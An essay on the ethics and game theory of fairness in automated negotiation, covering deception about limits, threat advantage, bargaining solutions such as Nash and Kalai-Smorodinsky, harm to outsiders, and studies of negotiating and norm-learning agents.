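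Sherwood (2025), in *An unreasonable assumption*, rejects the comparison between negotiation and poker. Nobody has to play poker, but most people in business have to negotiate as part of their jobs, and a couple buying their first home have to live somewhere. They have not assumed the risk of being lied to, because others have imposed it on them. He allows a possible exception for places like a tourist bazaar, where the goods aren't necessities and everybody knows the custom. He also thinks the lies are unnecessary, since a negotiator can make it a policy never to discuss best or final offers.

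Dees and Cramton (1991) argue in *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier* that the obligation to be candid rests on trust that others will follow the same rule, and that it weakens where there are no grounds for that trust. If they are right, the operator of a marketplace for agents affects what the agents' principals owe each other. An operator who checks claims and removes liars gives everyone grounds for trust, and therefore a stronger obligation to be truthful.

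In the earlier example, the buyer understates his ceiling to Cognizant's arbiter and gets the trip for $930, while the seller still makes $20 more than his minimum. For Sherwood the deal is unfair, but Strudler could accept it if the seller knew that buyers understate their limits and was free to sell elsewhere. The dispute therefore depends largely on what the people behind the agents know. A shopper whose assistant haggles in the background may not realise it is doing so, and then Strudler's defence fails too. Honesty is a sound requirement for agents that deal with the public, but it is less clear that every false reservation price makes a deal unfair between two firms whose staff understand what their agents do.

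### What each party has without a deal

Whether a deal leaves someone worse off depends on what would have happened without it. So, usually, do the terms. Suppose that two parties can divide 100 between them and that each extra unit is always worth the same to each. They split equally whatever they gain over their fallbacks, d₁ and d₂. The first party then gets

x₁ = d₁ + ½(100 − d₁ − d₂) = 50 + ½(d₁ − d₂)

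and the second gets the rest. The Nash solution, which the next section explains, gives the same division in this case.

| What happens without a deal | Fallbacks | Gain to split | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither party has an alternative | (0, 0) | 100 | 50/50 |
| The first party has another offer worth 40 | (40, 0) | 60 | 70/30 |
| The first party carries out a threat that costs the second 40 | (0, −40) | 140 | 70/30 |

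Only the difference between the fallbacks affects the division. A party with no alternative can therefore do as well by threatening damage as it would by finding a good offer elsewhere. If the threat works, the threatening party loses nothing, because the two sides agree and it never has to carry out the threat. It can benefit even when carrying out the threat would hurt both sides. If doing so would lose the threatening party 10, the fallbacks are (−10, −40) and it still gets 65.

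Taken literally, Sherwood's condition that nobody should end up worse off than without a deal does not rule out extortion. The extorted second party ends up with 30 instead of −40, an apparent gain of 70. That is more than the 30 it gains when the first party has a genuine offer elsewhere.

Something else has to rule out the threat. Sherwood says that negotiation is rooted in mutual consent, and he could argue that a threatened party hasn't consented. Guzmán and Munger say explicitly that an exchange is voluntary only if neither party coerces the other by threatening direct harm, such as violence or the disclosure of embarrassing secrets. Luban reports a study in which hundreds of lawyers worked on a negotiation problem and one side learned that the other side's clients were illegal immigrants. Many of the lawyers used the threat of deportation to force a better settlement. An agent that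 found such a fact in its principal's files could easily do the same, and a record of what each party gained relative to its fallback would not reveal anything wrong.

### The pianist and the trumpeter

Threats of this kind were behind an early dispute about whether bargaining theory can define fairness. Richard Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to a problem in ethics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021). In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), he imagined two neighbours, Luke, who plays classical piano, and Matthew, who plays jazz trumpet. Each spoils the other's music when both play at once. Braithwaite tried to calculate how an arbitrator could divide the evenings fairly, and his answer gave Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

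Matthew gets more because of what happens if they fail to agree. He would rather both of them play at once than neither play, while Luke would prefer silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play every evening, and Luke has more to lose if he does.

Rawls objected to this result. Matthew has done nothing to deserve the extra evenings, and gets them only because noise bothers him less. Rawls pointed out that if Matthew played the drums instead and didn't care at all whether Luke was playing, the same reasoning would make it fair for Matthew to play whenever he liked. Rawls therefore refused to count threat advantage as a principle of justice.

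A defender of Braithwaite's approach might reply that Matthew has no reason to accept terms that ignore his power, since he can go on playing. Unions also threaten to strike when they bargain for wages, and few people think this makes every wage agreement unjust. But workers on strike withhold labour that they are free to withhold, whereas Matthew fills Luke's house with noise. And although Matthew's power might make it prudent for Luke to settle, Luke could still have a legitimate complaint about the terms.

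Rawls later extended the point well beyond threats. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes Rawls's view in *Justice as Fairness* that the conditions for a fair agreement "must eliminate the bargaining advantages" that build up in any society over time. Rawls lists political power, wealth and native endowment alongside threat advantage. By that standard, even the fallbacks (40, 0) are suspect if the 40 comes from inherited money. But Rawls was describing an agreement on the principles of a whole society, so one can share his objection to Matthew's threat and still let an ordinary seller mention that she has another offer.

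### Where Gauthier lets the bargaining start

Every theory that bases morality or politics on an agreement has to say where the parties stand before they agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this was the state of nature for the early modern philosophers and the *initial bargaining position* for David Gauthier. *Morals by agreement* (Gauthier, 1986) rejects two ways of defining this position. The economist James Buchanan placed it at the outcome people would reach without cooperating, which could include whatever they had taken from each other by force. The game theorist John Harsanyi placed it at the *threat point*, where each party carries out its threat against the other.

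Gauthier instead excludes any advantage people gain by worsening the situation of others. He calls this condition the *proviso*. It comes from Robert Nozick's interpretation of Locke, who said that people who take land or goods for themselves must leave "enough, and as good" for everyone else.

In the division of 100, the proviso separates two cases that the formula treats alike. It disallows the fallbacks (0, −40) because the first party's advantage consists of damage to the second. The parties then start from (0, 0) and get 50 each. It allows the fallbacks (40, 0) if the first party did not get its other offer at the second party's expense, and the division then remains 70/30. Lehning, in *Right Constraints?*, quotes Gauthier's reason for emphasizing the starting point: "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". Under the formula, half of any unfair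 advantage at the start carries over into the result.

As Lehning points out, rights in Gauthier's theory are the basis of the agreement, not its object. People have these rights before they bargain, so some of the morality in *Morals by Agreement* precedes any agreement. This is awkward for Nallur and Collier, who cite Gauthier in support of letting agents work out a code of conduct among themselves. If Gauthier is right, someone has to settle, before the tournament starts, what the agents may not do to one another.

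It is also unclear which rights the proviso supports. *Liberties, Not Rights* argues that Gauthier's attempt to derive property rights from it fails, and that his principles give people wide liberty to use physical things but relatively few rights to keep others from interfering. Suppose the first party's fallback of 40 comes from a well it has fenced off. If it has an exclusive right to the well, the fallbacks are (40, 0). If the second party is just as free to draw water, and each would get 20 from it, the fallbacks are (20, 20) and the parties end up with 50 each. The proviso can't determine the fallbacks until someone has decided who owns the well. In practice an agent will rely on the law to determine what its principal owns, so the fairness of the agreement is limited by the fairness of that law.

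### Bargaining with someone in need

The other party may be desperate even though nobody has threatened or robbed them. Guzmán and Munger say that a negotiator has *unconscionable bargaining power* when the weaker party is in dire need and the stronger party's alternative is vastly better. In their example, the father of a starving family can sell a kidney to a wealthy woman with renal failure. She can refuse the deal because her husband is willing to donate one of his kidneys, but if the father refuses, his family will starve.

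Banning the sale would leave the family worse off in its own judgment, so Guzmán and Munger think it would be paradoxical to ban it out of concern for the family. They would permit the exchange but restrict its terms by requiring the stronger party to bargain as though the weaker had a better fallback than he really has. One raises this imaginary fallback until the stronger party's power would no longer be unconscionable, but not past the point where a deal would offer no gain.

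Suppose again that the fallbacks are (40, 0), and that for the second party 0 means losing her home. Someone who considers any gap above 20 too large would raise the second party's fallback to 20. That leaves 40 to split, so the division becomes 60/40 instead of 70/30. A radical egalitarian who tolerates no gap would raise it to 40, which gives 50/50. A radical libertarian who accepts any gap would leave it at 0. Guzmán and Munger don't say which of these people is right, but a stronger party that already has a view about inequality can use their method to work out how to act on it.

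The procedure is described as an algorithm and could be built into a negotiating agent, but the agent would have to know how badly off the other party is. In the model, greater need lowers the gap that counts as acceptable, so people could get better terms by exaggerating their need. An agent that makes allowances for desperate people therefore needs a way to check that they are telling the truth.

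### Fair terms and bad settlements

The case of Rich and Poor tests Sherwood's claim that his conditions are sufficient. Rich really would have walked away, so he told no lie. Poor leaves with $100 instead of nothing. Rich isn't selling essential goods at a monopolist's price. Under the conditions as stated, the division of $900 and $100 appears fair.

Sherwood answers that distributive justice is chiefly the responsibility of society as a whole. An individual may have a separate, narrower duty to aid, which takes precedence in cases of dire need and requires that the negotiation stop. Rich should therefore stop bargaining and help if Poor has nothing to eat, but if Poor is merely much less well off, the remedy is taxes and public services.

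This division of labour has some merit. People selling bicycles can't be expected to investigate each buyer's finances, and if poorer customers were always entitled to better terms, some sellers would avoid them. But it works only if society does its part. Rawls made a fair background one of the conditions for fair bets. Sherwood's conditions don't include it, so he and Rawls disagree about every bargain struck in an unjust society. It seems possible to accept part of each view. Sherwood may be right that Rich isn't the person who should remedy Poor's poverty, but that doesn't make the bargain fair, since a deal can be unfair because of a background that neither party created.

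Luban also worries about settlements that betray a principle, and he quotes the legal scholar Owen Fiss, who wrote that parties "might settle while leaving justice undone". In one case, a lawyer who had failed to become a partner won a ruling from the US Supreme Court that partnerships could be sued for sex discrimination. She then settled with her firm for an undisclosed sum, and no court ever examined how the firm promoted people. Though the terms may have been honest and good for both sides, she gave up what Luban calls *voice*, the chance to argue a point of principle in public, and other women lost the benefit of having it decided.

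People who refuse to settle may fail their principles too. An environmental group may accept an offer to preserve part of a wilderness because it could lose the whole area in court. Luban calls this the *paradox of compromise*. Anyone committed to a principle wants to see it put into practice, which usually means giving up part of it.

He imagines a nation in which half the people believe in giving to each according to need and the other half in giving to each according to work. They compromise on paying people for their work, with a guaranteed minimum for those whose pay does not cover their basic needs. If either half was right, the compromise is wrong. No one believes in it, although everyone had good reason to accept it.

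Sherwood could reply that his theory is about the fairness of agreements and that he never said a fairly negotiated principle must be true. That seems correct. But then, even if his conditions are sufficient for fairness, meeting them when agents negotiate over ethical profiles could show only that the principals treated each other fairly, not that the resulting policy is morally right.

### The people who are not at the table

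Sherwood states his conditions as duties towards the other side of the negotiation, so the research institute and the conservation agency could satisfy all of them and still send their drone over the village. Albin (2002), who writes about international negotiations over global public goods, treats representation and agenda-setting as matters of fairness in their own right. The drone negotiation failed on both, because it left the villagers unrepresented and covered only picture quality and nesting sites, so privacy never came up. Ethical Systems, which publishes guidance on business ethics, also draws attention to which stakeholders take part and whether anyone represents those who are absent.

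Harm to outsiders is harder to judge when it comes through prices. Suppose two firms make the same garden chair at a cost of $60. Ten customers would pay up to $100 for one, and another ten up to $75. Competition between the firms keeps the price at $65, so all twenty customers buy a chair. The firms' agents then negotiate and agree to charge $90.

The two firms bargain on fair terms, since their agents tell each other the truth and neither firm has leverage over the other. Their joint profit rises from $100 to $300. The ten customers who want a chair most now pay $25 more each, and the others go without a chair for which they would have paid $10 more than the old price. Altogether, the customers lose $350, while the firms gain $200.

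Sherwood's leverage condition mentions cartels, but only in combination with essential goods and discriminatory pricing. Garden chairs are not essential, and the firms charge everyone the same price. If they sold insulin and set each patient's price by how desperate the patient was, the condition would apply to their dealings with patients, but not to the agreement between the firms. Sherwood would have some reason to extend his conditions, since he describes them partly as a way to counter market failure.

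Guzmán and Munger's test wouldn't rule out the chair cartel either. They count an exchange as voluntary only if it imposes no large uncompensated costs on outsiders, but they exclude costs that come through prices. Their test might still rule out regular filming of village gardens. They have good reason to exclude price effects, because a rule against all harm through prices would forbid competition. If a third firm started selling the chair for $62, for example, it would take business from the first two, and they would have no right to complain.

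*Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) suggests a way to tell the two cases apart. The all-affected principle holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and the chapter argues that the ability to make voluntary agreements can sometimes be enough of a say. A customer who dislikes one firm's price can buy from another. The new competitor at $62 gives customers more of that power, and the two agents who fixed the price at $90 took most of it away. The villagers under the drone never had it, because there was no one they could make a better agreement with. More honesty between the two agents would not help the customers. It would probably keep the price at $90 for longer, because a cartel lasts longer when its members keep their word.

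## Comparing the outcome with the other possible agreements

Agents can bargain honestly and without threats and still settle on a deal that gives one principal most of the benefit. To say that they should have chosen another deal, a judge needs a way to rank the deals available to them. Efficiency rules out the wasteful ones but usually leaves several. Economists have proposed many rules for choosing among those, and four of the best known often select different deals.

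Suppose a charity offers to lend two neighbours, Carla and Dev, a generator if they can agree on who uses it when. Carla wants it for her recording studio and Dev for his refrigerator and heating. Their agents find five workable timetables and score each one by how much Carla and Dev would gain compared with the disagreement point, where neither gets the generator. Timetable P is worth 20 to Carla and 1 to Dev. The others are Q (14, 5), R (11, 6), S (7, 7) and T (1, 10). All five are efficient. A better fallback for either neighbour would change that neighbour's scores.

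### Four ways to choose

Carla's gain is g₁ and Dev's is g₂. The most Carla can gain from any timetable is b₁ = 20, and the most Dev can gain is b₂ = 10.

- The *utilitarian rule* picks the deal with the largest sum, g₁ + g₂.
- The *Nash rule* picks the deal with the largest product, g₁ × g₂.
- The *Kalai-Smorodinsky rule* compares each person's gain with the best they could have got. It picks the deal for which the smaller of g₁/b₁ and g₂/b₂ is as large as possible.
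- The *egalitarian* or *maximin rule* picks the deal for which the smaller of g₁ and g₂ is as large as possible.

| Timetable | Gains (Carla, Dev) | Sum | Product | Smaller share of best gain | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (20, 1) | **21** | 20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Q | (14, 5) | 19 | **70** | 0.50 | 5 |
| R | (11, 6) | 17 | 66 | **0.55** | 6 |
| S | (7, 7) | 14 | 49 | 0.35 | **7** |
| T | (1, 10) | 11 | 10 | 0.05 | 1 |

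Each of the four rules leads to a different timetable, so anyone who calls the agents' choice correct has to explain why the rule they judge it by is the right one.

### The moral case for each rule

The utilitarian rule counts a unit of benefit equally whoever receives it. In moving from Q to P, Dev loses 4 and Carla gains 6, so the rule favors P. John Harsanyi, the game theorist whose threat point Gauthier rejected, defended adding up utilities in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He proved that if each person and an impartial judge all make consistent choices under risk, and the judge is indifferent between two options whenever everyone affected is, then the judge must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so to get equal ones Harsanyi imagined a judge with an equal chance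 of being any of the people concerned. Someone with an even chance of being Carla or Dev would expect 10.5 from P and 7 from S.

Rawls's veil of ignorance is a similar device, but Rawls thought people behind it would protect themselves against the worst position instead of gambling on the average. Harsanyi's argument also requires utilities to measure how well a person's life goes. Other critics doubt that they do, because utilities of this kind represent what the person would choose under risk.

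A large sum can also come from a deal that one side would refuse. A timetable worth 30 to Carla and −2 to Dev, who would be kept awake by the running engine, has a sum of 28. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that limiting the rule to deals that leave nobody worse off than no agreement avoids this. That limit makes the rule less like utilitarianism, and so does counting only the gains of the people negotiating. If the noise under P makes another neighbour worse off by 5, a utilitarian should prefer Q.

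The Nash rule compares proportional changes. Moving from R to Q multiplies Carla's gain by 1.27 and divides Dev's by 1.2, so the product of their gains rises. Moving on from Q to P would multiply Carla's gain by 1.43 but divide Dev's by 5, so the product would fall. The moral idea is roughly that a person shouldn't have to accept a change that reduces their gain by a larger factor than it increases the other side's.

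The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule comes from *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975). It is appealing because each person gives up a similar share of their best possible gain. R gives Carla 55% of her best possible gain and Dev 60% of his. When there are two parties, Gauthier's rule about concessions gives the same result as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

The egalitarian rule, which Kalai (1977) developed in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, treats the deal as something the parties produce together and should benefit from equally. The rule differs from Rawls's view, though people sometimes call it Rawlsian, because Rawls was concerned with how well off people are overall, not with how much they gain from one deal. Helping the worst-off person means choosing P if Carla is so poor that she will be worse off than Dev under any timetable, and T if Dev is the poor one. The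 egalitarian rule picks S in both cases.

### The axioms

Theorists usually defend a bargaining solution by the *axioms* it satisfies, which are general properties they think any good rule should have. *Symmetry* requires equal gains when the two parties' possible gains mirror each other. *Scale invariance* requires that multiplying one party's numbers by a positive constant not change which deal the rule picks. *Independence* requires that the rule's choice stay the same when a deal it did not pick is removed. *Monotonicity*, in its strongest form, requires that adding a possible deal never make anyone worse off.

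| Rule | Efficient | Symmetric | Scale-invariant | Independent | Extra deals never hurt anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only if nobody's best possible gain changes |
| Egalitarian | Nearly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The egalitarian rule is only nearly efficient because it can't tell (7, 7) from (9, 7). The smaller gain is 7 in both.

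Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proved that his rule is the only one with the first four properties. He rescales the utilities so that the deal with the largest product is worth 1 to each party. No other deal can then have utilities that sum to more than 2, because some lottery between that deal and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, the maximum. All the possible deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set in which no sum exceeds 2, and there symmetry and efficiency require (1, 1). Independence then requires the same choice from the smaller set of available deals.

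Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with a form of monotonicity and got their rule instead. Kıbrıs explains that the egalitarian rule follows from the strongest form of monotonicity if one drops scale invariance and slightly weakens the efficiency requirement.

These theorems assume that the parties can agree to lotteries, which Carla and Dev have not considered. If they tossed a coin between Q and T, each would get 7.5 on average (in Carla's case, the average of 14 and 1). That is more than the 7 each would get from S, so the egalitarian rule picks the coin toss when lotteries are allowed. But one of them will end up with less than 7 however the coin lands. Whether the toss is fairer than S depends on whether fairness concerns people's chances or their results. Nash accepted that a fair bargain might use chance to decide who benefits. For cases where lotteries are not acceptable,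 *n-Person Nonconvex Bargaining* extends the family of rules that includes the egalitarian one and gives axioms for it.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Multiplying all of Dev's numbers by three changes the timetables to P (20, 3), Q (14, 15), R (11, 18), S (7, 21) and T (1, 30). The utilitarian rule switches from P to T, which has the largest sum, 31. The egalitarian rule switches from S to Q, where the smaller gain is 14. The Nash rule still picks Q because every product has tripled, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule still picks R because each of Dev's gains is still the same share of his best gain.

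Whether the choice should change depends on why the numbers changed. Dev's agent may have switched from a ten-point scale to a thirty-point one, while Dev's situation stayed the same. Or Dev may have fallen ill and need the generator for a machine that helps him breathe, so that each timetable matters three times as much to him as before. Most people would think his illness gives him a stronger claim to the generator. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules can't reflect this, because they give the same answer in both cases.

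In the theory Nash used, a person's utilities represent their preferences between outcomes and gambles. The same utilities multiplied by a positive constant represent the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. In one of his examples, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, but the scales are arbitrary, so these figures don't show that Bill benefited more.

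The utilitarian and egalitarian rules need *interpersonal comparisons of utility*, which here means comparing a unit of Carla's gain with a unit of Dev's. Many economists reject such comparisons. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends them on grounds of both common sense and theory, and argues that questions about equality and distribution require them. He draws on Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, observes that bargainers may compare utilities either to find the greatest total benefit or to share it equitably. Even if Carla and Dev knew that Dev's gains counted three times as much as Carla's, they would still have to choose between these aims.

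Avoiding comparisons between people has some moral merit. Dev can't get a better timetable by having his agent inflate all his scores, and neither person has to prove how much they would suffer. This suits two firms, or two people selling each other books. But when one side is in serious need, that may be the most important fact, and a scale-invariant rule leaves it out.

Many negotiating agents compare how much different people benefit without anyone having defended the comparison. If each agent's scoring formula gives its principal's best deal a 1 and no deal a 0, then adding two agents' scores assumes that Carla's best timetable is as good for her as Dev's is for him. On that scale, the sum picks Q instead of P, and the egalitarian rule picks R, as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) proves a general version of this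 agreement between the two rules. With any number of parties, an extended Kalai-Smorodinsky rule amounts to maximin on rescaled utilities, raising the smallest share first, then the next smallest, and so on.

Even under a scale-invariant rule, people's circumstances can affect the result through their attitudes to risk. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union, where the two sides must agree on a tariff t between 0 and 1 on European imports. The Union wants a low tariff and the country wants a high one. If their utilities are 1 − t and t, the Nash rule sets the tariff at ½. If the country becomes more cautious, so that its utility is √t, the product (1 − t)√t is largest at t = ⅓, which is worse for the country. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule the tariff falls less, to about 0.38. Kıbrıs reports that under both rules a party does better when its opponent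 is more risk-averse. People with little money are often cautious because they can't afford a loss, so they can get a worse agreement under these rules because they are poor.

The country could avoid the loss by having its agent pretend not to mind risk, which would bring the tariff back to ½. According to Kıbrıs, when parties divide a single good under the Nash rule, each does best to appear as indifferent to risk as it can, and they end up with equal shares. So in this case lying could produce a division that many people would consider fairer.

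### Deals nobody picks, and parties who aren't equal

Nash defended independence by imagining two people who would agree on a particular deal from a large set. He argued that if a smaller set also contains that deal, they should be willing to agree in advance to consider only the smaller set. Kalai and Smorodinsky disagreed, because a deal that nobody picks may still affect what is fair.

Suppose timetable T turns out to be impossible. The Nash rule still picks Q. But Dev's best possible gain has fallen from 10 to 7, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule switches from R to Q. Dev's gain drops from 6 to 5 and Carla's rises from 11 to 14. A defender of the switch would say that Dev gave up 4 of a possible 10 under R, and that he has less to give up now. Carla could reply that T was worth only 1 to her and she would never have accepted it, so it shouldn't have improved Dev's terms.

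Carla's reply is especially strong when software draws up the list of possible deals. Dev's agent could add a far-fetched timetable worth 30 to him and 0.1 to her. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the outcome would then change from R to S, and Dev would get 7 instead of 6, although nobody takes the new timetable seriously. Someone would have to decide which deals belong on the list before using the rule.

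The Nash rule has trouble with a different kind of new deal, because adding one can leave a person worse off. Suppose a sixth timetable, worth 18 to Carla and 4 to Dev, becomes possible. Its product is 72, so the Nash rule picks it over Q. Dev loses a point even though the only change is that the neighbours have one more option. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule still picks R. A defender of Nash could reply that Carla gains 4 while Dev loses only 1, but that compares two people's utilities, which the Nash rule was supposed to avoid.

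Symmetry is open to a different objection. Nash said that it expresses equal bargaining skill, which real parties may not have. Kıbrıs describes what happens without it. All of Nash's other axioms allow a family of weighted rules, which maximise

g₁ᵖ × g₂¹⁻ᵖ

where p is Carla's bargaining power, between 0 and 1. With p = ½ the rule picks Q. If Dev has 60% of the weight it picks R, with 75% it picks S and with 90% it picks T. If Carla has 90% it picks P. The weighted rule can therefore support any of the five timetables, and a judge who uses it has to justify the weights.

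Unequal weights could be morally justified if Carla's agent represents her alone while Dev's represents a block of forty flats, or if Dev has a much greater need. Bargaining power is a poor reason for unequal weights, as Rawls argued about threat advantage. Symmetry is therefore more convincing as a demand for equal treatment than as a description of the parties, but it should apply only to parties whose claims are equal.

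### Predicting a bargain and recommending one

A rule can predict what rational bargainers will agree to or recommend what they ought to agree to. Nash mainly meant his rule as a prediction. He described the solution as "the amount of satisfaction each individual should expect to get", although he also called the outcomes fair bargains. According to Kıbrıs, a good predictive rule describes real negotiations well, while a good recommendation gives the parties a useful compromise, as an arbitrator's proposal should.

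Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, proposed a second way to reach a solution, by modelling the negotiation itself. Later economists did this for alternating offers, the protocol that many negotiating agents use. Suppose that two agents take turns to propose a division of 100, and that waiting one round reduces the value of a deal to δ times what it was. A proposer who wants x has to leave the other agent as much as it could get by refusing and making the next proposal, which is δx. So

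100 − x = δx, and x = 100/(1 + δ).

With δ = 0.9 the first proposer gets about 52.6, and with δ = 0.99 about 50.3. As the agents lose less by waiting, the division approaches the 50/50 split given by the Nash rule.

This gives a reason to expect well-informed, patient agents to settle near the Nash outcome, but it doesn't show that they should. Matthew got his extra evenings because he could threaten to play the trumpet, which doesn't mean he deserved them.

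The axioms can support a recommendation if each of them also makes moral sense. Prediction and recommendation differ for the broken bicycle that sold for $38. The agents weren't equally skilled, so there was no reason to predict a symmetric outcome. Someone could still criticise the price for being far from what a symmetric rule would give, but they would have to know both people's limits to say how far.

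### What the numbers leave out

All four rules use only the parties' utilities and the disagreement point. Kıbrıs calls this *welfarism* and notes that it has been criticized because two very different negotiations get the same solution if their numbers match. For example, Dev may have spent three weekends repairing the generator while Carla did nothing. Many people would think Dev deserves more of the benefit, but his work doesn't affect any rule's choice unless it changes the scores.

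Some rights affect the numbers, but others don't. If Dev owned the generator, he could use it without Carla's agreement, so his fallback would be better. But if P worked only when Dev's teenage son missed school to refuel the engine, P would still score (20, 1), even though the boy has a right to his education.

One could follow quasi-pure procedural justice by removing impermissible deals and then applying a rule to the rest. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, however, removing a deal can have an odd effect on the choice among those that remain. If T is the timetable that deprives the boy of his schooling, removing it moves the choice from R to Q, so Dev's claim to R would have depended on a timetable he had no right to.

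The rules also use preferences as given. Suppose Dev has lived without electricity for so long that he no longer hopes for much, and scores T at 7 instead of 10. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule then picks Q, and he gets one point less because of his low expectations. Satisfying a landlord's prejudice counts as a gain like any other. A judge who wants to discount prejudice or correct for resignation needs a theory of what is good for people, which a bargaining rule doesn't provide.

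### Scoring automated negotiations

Engineers have begun to use these solutions to measure whether agents bargain fairly. Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology show the approach and some of its problems. *Integrating fairness in opponent modeling* (Trestioreanu, 2022) describes the Nash solution as a well-known measure of fair distribution and says that fair procedure is harder to quantify. It also says that the Nash solution maximises social welfare, which is true only if social welfare means the product of gains. On the generator list, Q has the largest product but P has the largest sum.

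In *Investigation of the fairness metrics in automated negotiations*, Rubio Bizcaino (2022) ran twenty tournaments among seven kinds of agent. Two were meant to be fair. One matched its opponent's concessions, and the other conceded generously at first and then more slowly. The other five considered only their own utility. Each negotiation covered seven issues with ten options each, so there were ten million possible deals, and the agents had up to 200 rounds to reach one.

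| Agent | Meant to be fair | Average distance from Nash point | Average distance from Kalai-Smorodinsky point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Yes | 0.129 | 0.140 |
| Random bidder | No | 0.131 | 0.173 |
| Changing concessions | Yes | 0.137 | 0.183 |
| Steady concessions | No | 0.142 | 0.205 |
| Early conceder | No | 0.155 | 0.200 |
| Late conceder | No | 0.157 | 0.205 |
| Hardliner | No | 0.257 | 0.302 |

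Rubio Bizcaino concluded that distance from these points was the most consistent single measure of fairness in the study. Yet the agent that came second on both measures made its offers at random, usually from deals it valued above 0.6. The thesis suggests also counting how long an agent takes to agree, since the random bidder needed about 29 rounds on average and the tit-for-tat agent about 187. That would filter out the random bidder, but a slow agreement is not obviously fairer than a quick one.

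The test was also somewhat circular, because Rubio Bizcaino decided in advance which agents were fair and preferred the metrics that matched those judgements. The results therefore show that the metrics detect certain strategies, but not whether those strategies lead to fair outcomes.

A more basic problem is that the distance from the Nash rule's choice depends on the scale of each person's numbers, even though the choice itself doesn't. On Carla and Dev's original list, P is slightly closer to Q than S is, at 7.2 against 7.3. If Dev's numbers triple, the distances become 13.4 and 9.2, and S is closer. So a fairness score based on distance relies on a comparison between people. The thesis scales each agent's utilities from 0 to 1, which is convenient but needs the same defence as any other comparison. Distance also doesn't show who benefited, so a deal that favours Carla can get the same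 score as one that favours Dev.

### Building the rules into agents

Other researchers want agents to apply a principle while they act. In *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) propose that designers give an *ethical posture* to both an agent and the system it belongs to. A system with a utilitarian posture would maximise total welfare, and one with an egalitarian posture would reduce differences in how well it satisfies people's preferences. An agent's posture can conflict with that of the system in which a person uses it. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) describes language-model agents that negotiate after one receives documents on an ethical framework such as utilitarianism or Rawlsian justice.

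Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, built and tested agents that learn a maximin principle. Four agents live on a small grid, where they look for berries and can eat them or throw them to each other. Their health declines over time, and an agent dies if its health reaches zero. After each action, an agent receives an extra reward of 0.4 if its ethics module finds that the well-being of the worst-off agent has risen. It loses 0.4 if it passed up a chance to raise that well-being. A behaviour counts as a norm once 90% of the agents have adopted it. One norm that emerged was to throw a berry when one's own health is high and a neighbour is doing badly.

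Woodgate and colleagues compared these agents with others that had no ethics module but also received a reward for throwing berries. In one scenario, each agent could pick berries only on its own plot, and some plots were richer than others. Well-being here means roughly how long an agent could survive on its health and berries.

| Average over 2,000 runs | Without the ethics module | With the ethics module |
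|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (0 is perfect equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Length of run, out of 50 steps | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The worst-off agents clearly had more in reserve, though the difference in berries eaten was not statistically significant. In this world, total well-being was also higher than the other agents achieved. But those agents weren't trying to maximise the total either, so the experiment can't show whether maximin would do better than a utilitarian rule, or how much it might lower total well-being where the two conflict.

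The simulation also avoids the hardest part of applying maximin to people. Every agent's well-being comes from the same formula, so the simulation doesn't require a judgment about whether a berry matters more to one agent than to another. The agents don't negotiate, and maximin is one of several considerations in their reward. Helping the worst-off earns 0.4, compared with 0.8 for eating a berry. Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are simple and that putting ethics into a reward means comparing different aims on a single numerical scale.

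The scale may not exist for moral preferences. Murukannaiah and colleagues argue that one can't in general treat people's preferences between values as expected utilities. In their example, Charlie, who is visually impaired, puts safety before privacy when he travels alone, and his agent photographs his surroundings and shares the pictures with his friends. When he travels with Dave, whom he trusts, he doesn't need to give up that privacy. They say that asking Charlie in a survey which value he prefers is unlikely to help, because answers to hypothetical moral questions poorly predict what people do. An agent would have to learn his preferences by watching him in different situations, and someone would still have to turn what it learned into numbers before any of the four rules could use it.

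## When the parties disagree about what is right

Moral disagreements are harder to bargain over than conflicts of interest. For example, two doctors disagree about who should receive a donated liver. One favours the patient who needs it most, and the other favours the patient who has made the most effort to stay healthy. A doctor who gives way will be helping to do something they believe is wrong, which is harder to accept than a bad price.

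Suppose that the doctors' agents score three patients out of 10 on each principle and agree to give the two principles equal weight.

| Patient | Need | Effort | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Jonas | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Kemal | 6 | 6 | **6** |

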